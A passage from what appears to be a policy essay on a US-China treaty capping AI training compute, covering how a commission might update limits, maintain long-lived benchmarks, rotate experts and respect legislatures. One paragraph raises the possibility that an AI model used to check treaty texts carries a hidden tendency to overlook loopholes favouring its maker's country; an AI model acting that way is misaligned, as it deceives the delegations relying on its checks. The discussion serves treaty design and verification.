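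The same draft would also limit training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP to methods on an approved list. Developers could not use a newly invented method in these runs until the technical body approved it, so delay would make the agreement stricter, whereas delay in updating a compute limit makes it looser. Using both rules would reduce the danger of a slow commission, but the list could also keep out methods that make models safer.

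### Tests that last longer than a year

To adjust a limit according to what models can do, the experts would need tests that give comparable results over several years. Most public tests don't last that long, because models soon answer nearly every question correctly. Developers may also train their models on similar questions, which raises scores more than it improves the underlying ability.

Ho and colleagues avoid the first problem by linking tests through the models that have taken several of them. A commission could plan for this by having its experts run each new test on some of the same models before retiring the old one, so they could place the scores from both on one scale. Each side could also replace a quarter of its secret questions at every session.

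The group could also use the scale to detect a sudden acceleration. In simulations, Ho and colleagues usually detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months. But when there was no acceleration, their method raised an alarm 38 per cent of the time on average. That is too often for an alarm to change the limit automatically, though it could reasonably require the experts to meet.

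### What happens when a rule expires?

How often the governments need to review a limit depends on how much error they will accept. If they accept a limit up to three times too high, they must correct it every 12 months when the requirement falls threefold a year, and about every six months when it falls tenfold. Two sessions a year would be just enough if the requirement falls at the rate Epoch AI considers its best guess. The experts would have to calculate the new figure before each session, since the SCC took 55 weeks to finish its first dismantling rules.

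An expiry date puts pressure on the governments to hold these reviews, but one of them may prefer to let the rule expire. New START's yearly exchange of missile-test data stopped when Russia refused to meet and agree on a number of launches. If a compute limit could expire in the same way, a government that wanted larger models could end the limit just by staying away from the meeting.

The governments could instead make the limit fall automatically, perhaps by half each year, unless they agreed on another figure. Half each year is the slow end of Ho's 80 per cent interval, so this cut would probably be too small. Both the government that wanted stricter rules and the one that wanted looser rules would still have a reason to negotiate. A steeper cut would let the stricter side get most of what it wanted by refusing every compromise.

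Full expiry suits exemptions better. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets its technical body exempt work such as safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. If each exemption ended after a year, the developers who benefited would have to show that their work was still harmless.

### New experts and contact between sessions

Experts' knowledge goes out of date too. The OPCW normally limits its professional staff to seven years of service. That would be too long for an engineer who writes rules about AI training. In late 2019, seven years before this autumn's talks, OpenAI had just released the full version of GPT-2, which could write plausible paragraphs but do little else.

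Eight of the twelve people on the roster suggested earlier are technical specialists. They could serve for two years, with four leaving each year, so that half would always have at least a year's experience of the talks. The lawyer, interpreters and intelligence officer could stay longer, so that someone would remember why the group had chosen a particular wording. Since a Top Secret clearance takes about eight months, the government would have to start vetting a cleared engineer's successor by about four months into the engineer's second year.

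Many questions can't wait for a session. The permanent message link that carried New START's notifications was durable because it also served other agreements. In June 2023 the United States stopped sending Russia most New START notifications, but it continued to announce missile launches under a 1988 agreement.

The two AI delegations could each appoint a secretary to exchange technical questions every week. If a developer was unsure how to count a new kind of training, its government could send the case to the other side and propose an answer. The experts could settle easy cases provisionally and leave the rest for the next session. The delegations should keep these exchanges out of the incident channel, where a routine question about number formats could delay an urgent warning.

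### AI tools for drafting and checking

People who write about AI agreements already use AI in their work. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code. Scher and colleagues used language models for research and drafting. In both cases, people checked the results.

A commission could use similar tools to find phrases that differ in meaning between the English and Chinese versions of a text. The experts could also write their counting rule as two computer programs, one from each language. An AI model could then invent thousands of unusual training runs and look for cases in which the programs gave different results. It could also search for the cheapest way to train a model at twice the limit while reporting a legal total. The experts would still have to decide whether each loophole was realistic and worth closing.

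These tools create a security risk, because a company that runs the model on its own computers could see drafts of rules that will bind it. A model might also have a hidden tendency to overlook loopholes that favour its maker's country. Each delegation could reduce both risks by downloading several models from different countries, running them offline and comparing their answers.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a more ambitious use, in which an AI system that both governments trust evaluates a secret model and reports only the agreed result. The inspectors would learn whether the model could do something dangerous without seeing its weights. But they say this depends on favourable developments in AI. The two governments would also have to agree on who trains the evaluating system, which might be as difficult as agreeing on an inspector.

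### Would quick changes bypass the legislatures?

A fast procedure gives officials and their advisers power that normally belongs to legislatures. The US Senate might approve a treaty that limits training runs to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and two years later a commission meeting in private might lower the limit to 10<sup>24</sup>. American companies could then face penalties for training that the Senate never voted to ban. The Senate anticipated this kind of problem when it approved New START in 2010, and declared that any agreement materially changing the treaty's obligations should come back to it for consent.

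A technical change can also alter the bargain between the two countries. Suppose an American company needs 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train a certain kind of model, and a Chinese company with less efficient methods needs 8 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Under a limit of 10<sup>25</sup>, both companies can train it. If the commission lowers the limit to 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, only the American company can. The Chinese experts would be right to treat the new limit as more than a technical adjustment, even if the calculation behind it was sound.

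The best answer to both objections is that leaving the number alone also changes the bargain. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, then after two years an unchanged limit will allow models that would once have needed a hundred times as much compute. But this argument holds only if the treaty specifies which abilities the limit is meant to keep out. Legislators who approved a number without a stated purpose could fairly insist on voting on any new one.

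The governments could limit the commission's freedom in several ways:

- **A permitted range.** The treaty could let the commission move the limit only between, say, 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Legislators would then have approved both ends in advance.
- **Protected subjects.** The Chemical Weapons Convention excludes its rules on challenge inspections (inspections at short notice of suspected sites) from simplified changes. An AI treaty could protect inspection rights and the voting rules in the same way.
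- **Time to object.** Legislatures could have three months to reject a change, as the European Parliament does. At a tenfold yearly fall, the limit would become 1.8 times too high during the wait, which is a reasonable price for their consent.
- **Stricter emergency changes only.** The commission could tighten a limit at once for a short period but would need the full procedure to loosen it.

None of these would stop a government from blocking a sensible update to win a concession elsewhere. The OPCW's members could have outvoted Russia on Novichok if they had failed to reach a deal, but in a commission of two, neither government could outvote the other. The automatic yearly cut would help because the limit would keep falling while the governments argued.

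With a permitted range, the legislatures would also have to revisit the limit regularly. The commission would use up the range from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup> in two years if the limit fell tenfold each year, or in about four if it fell threefold. The governments would then have to ask for a new range, and legislators could judge from the test results whether a compute limit was still worth having.
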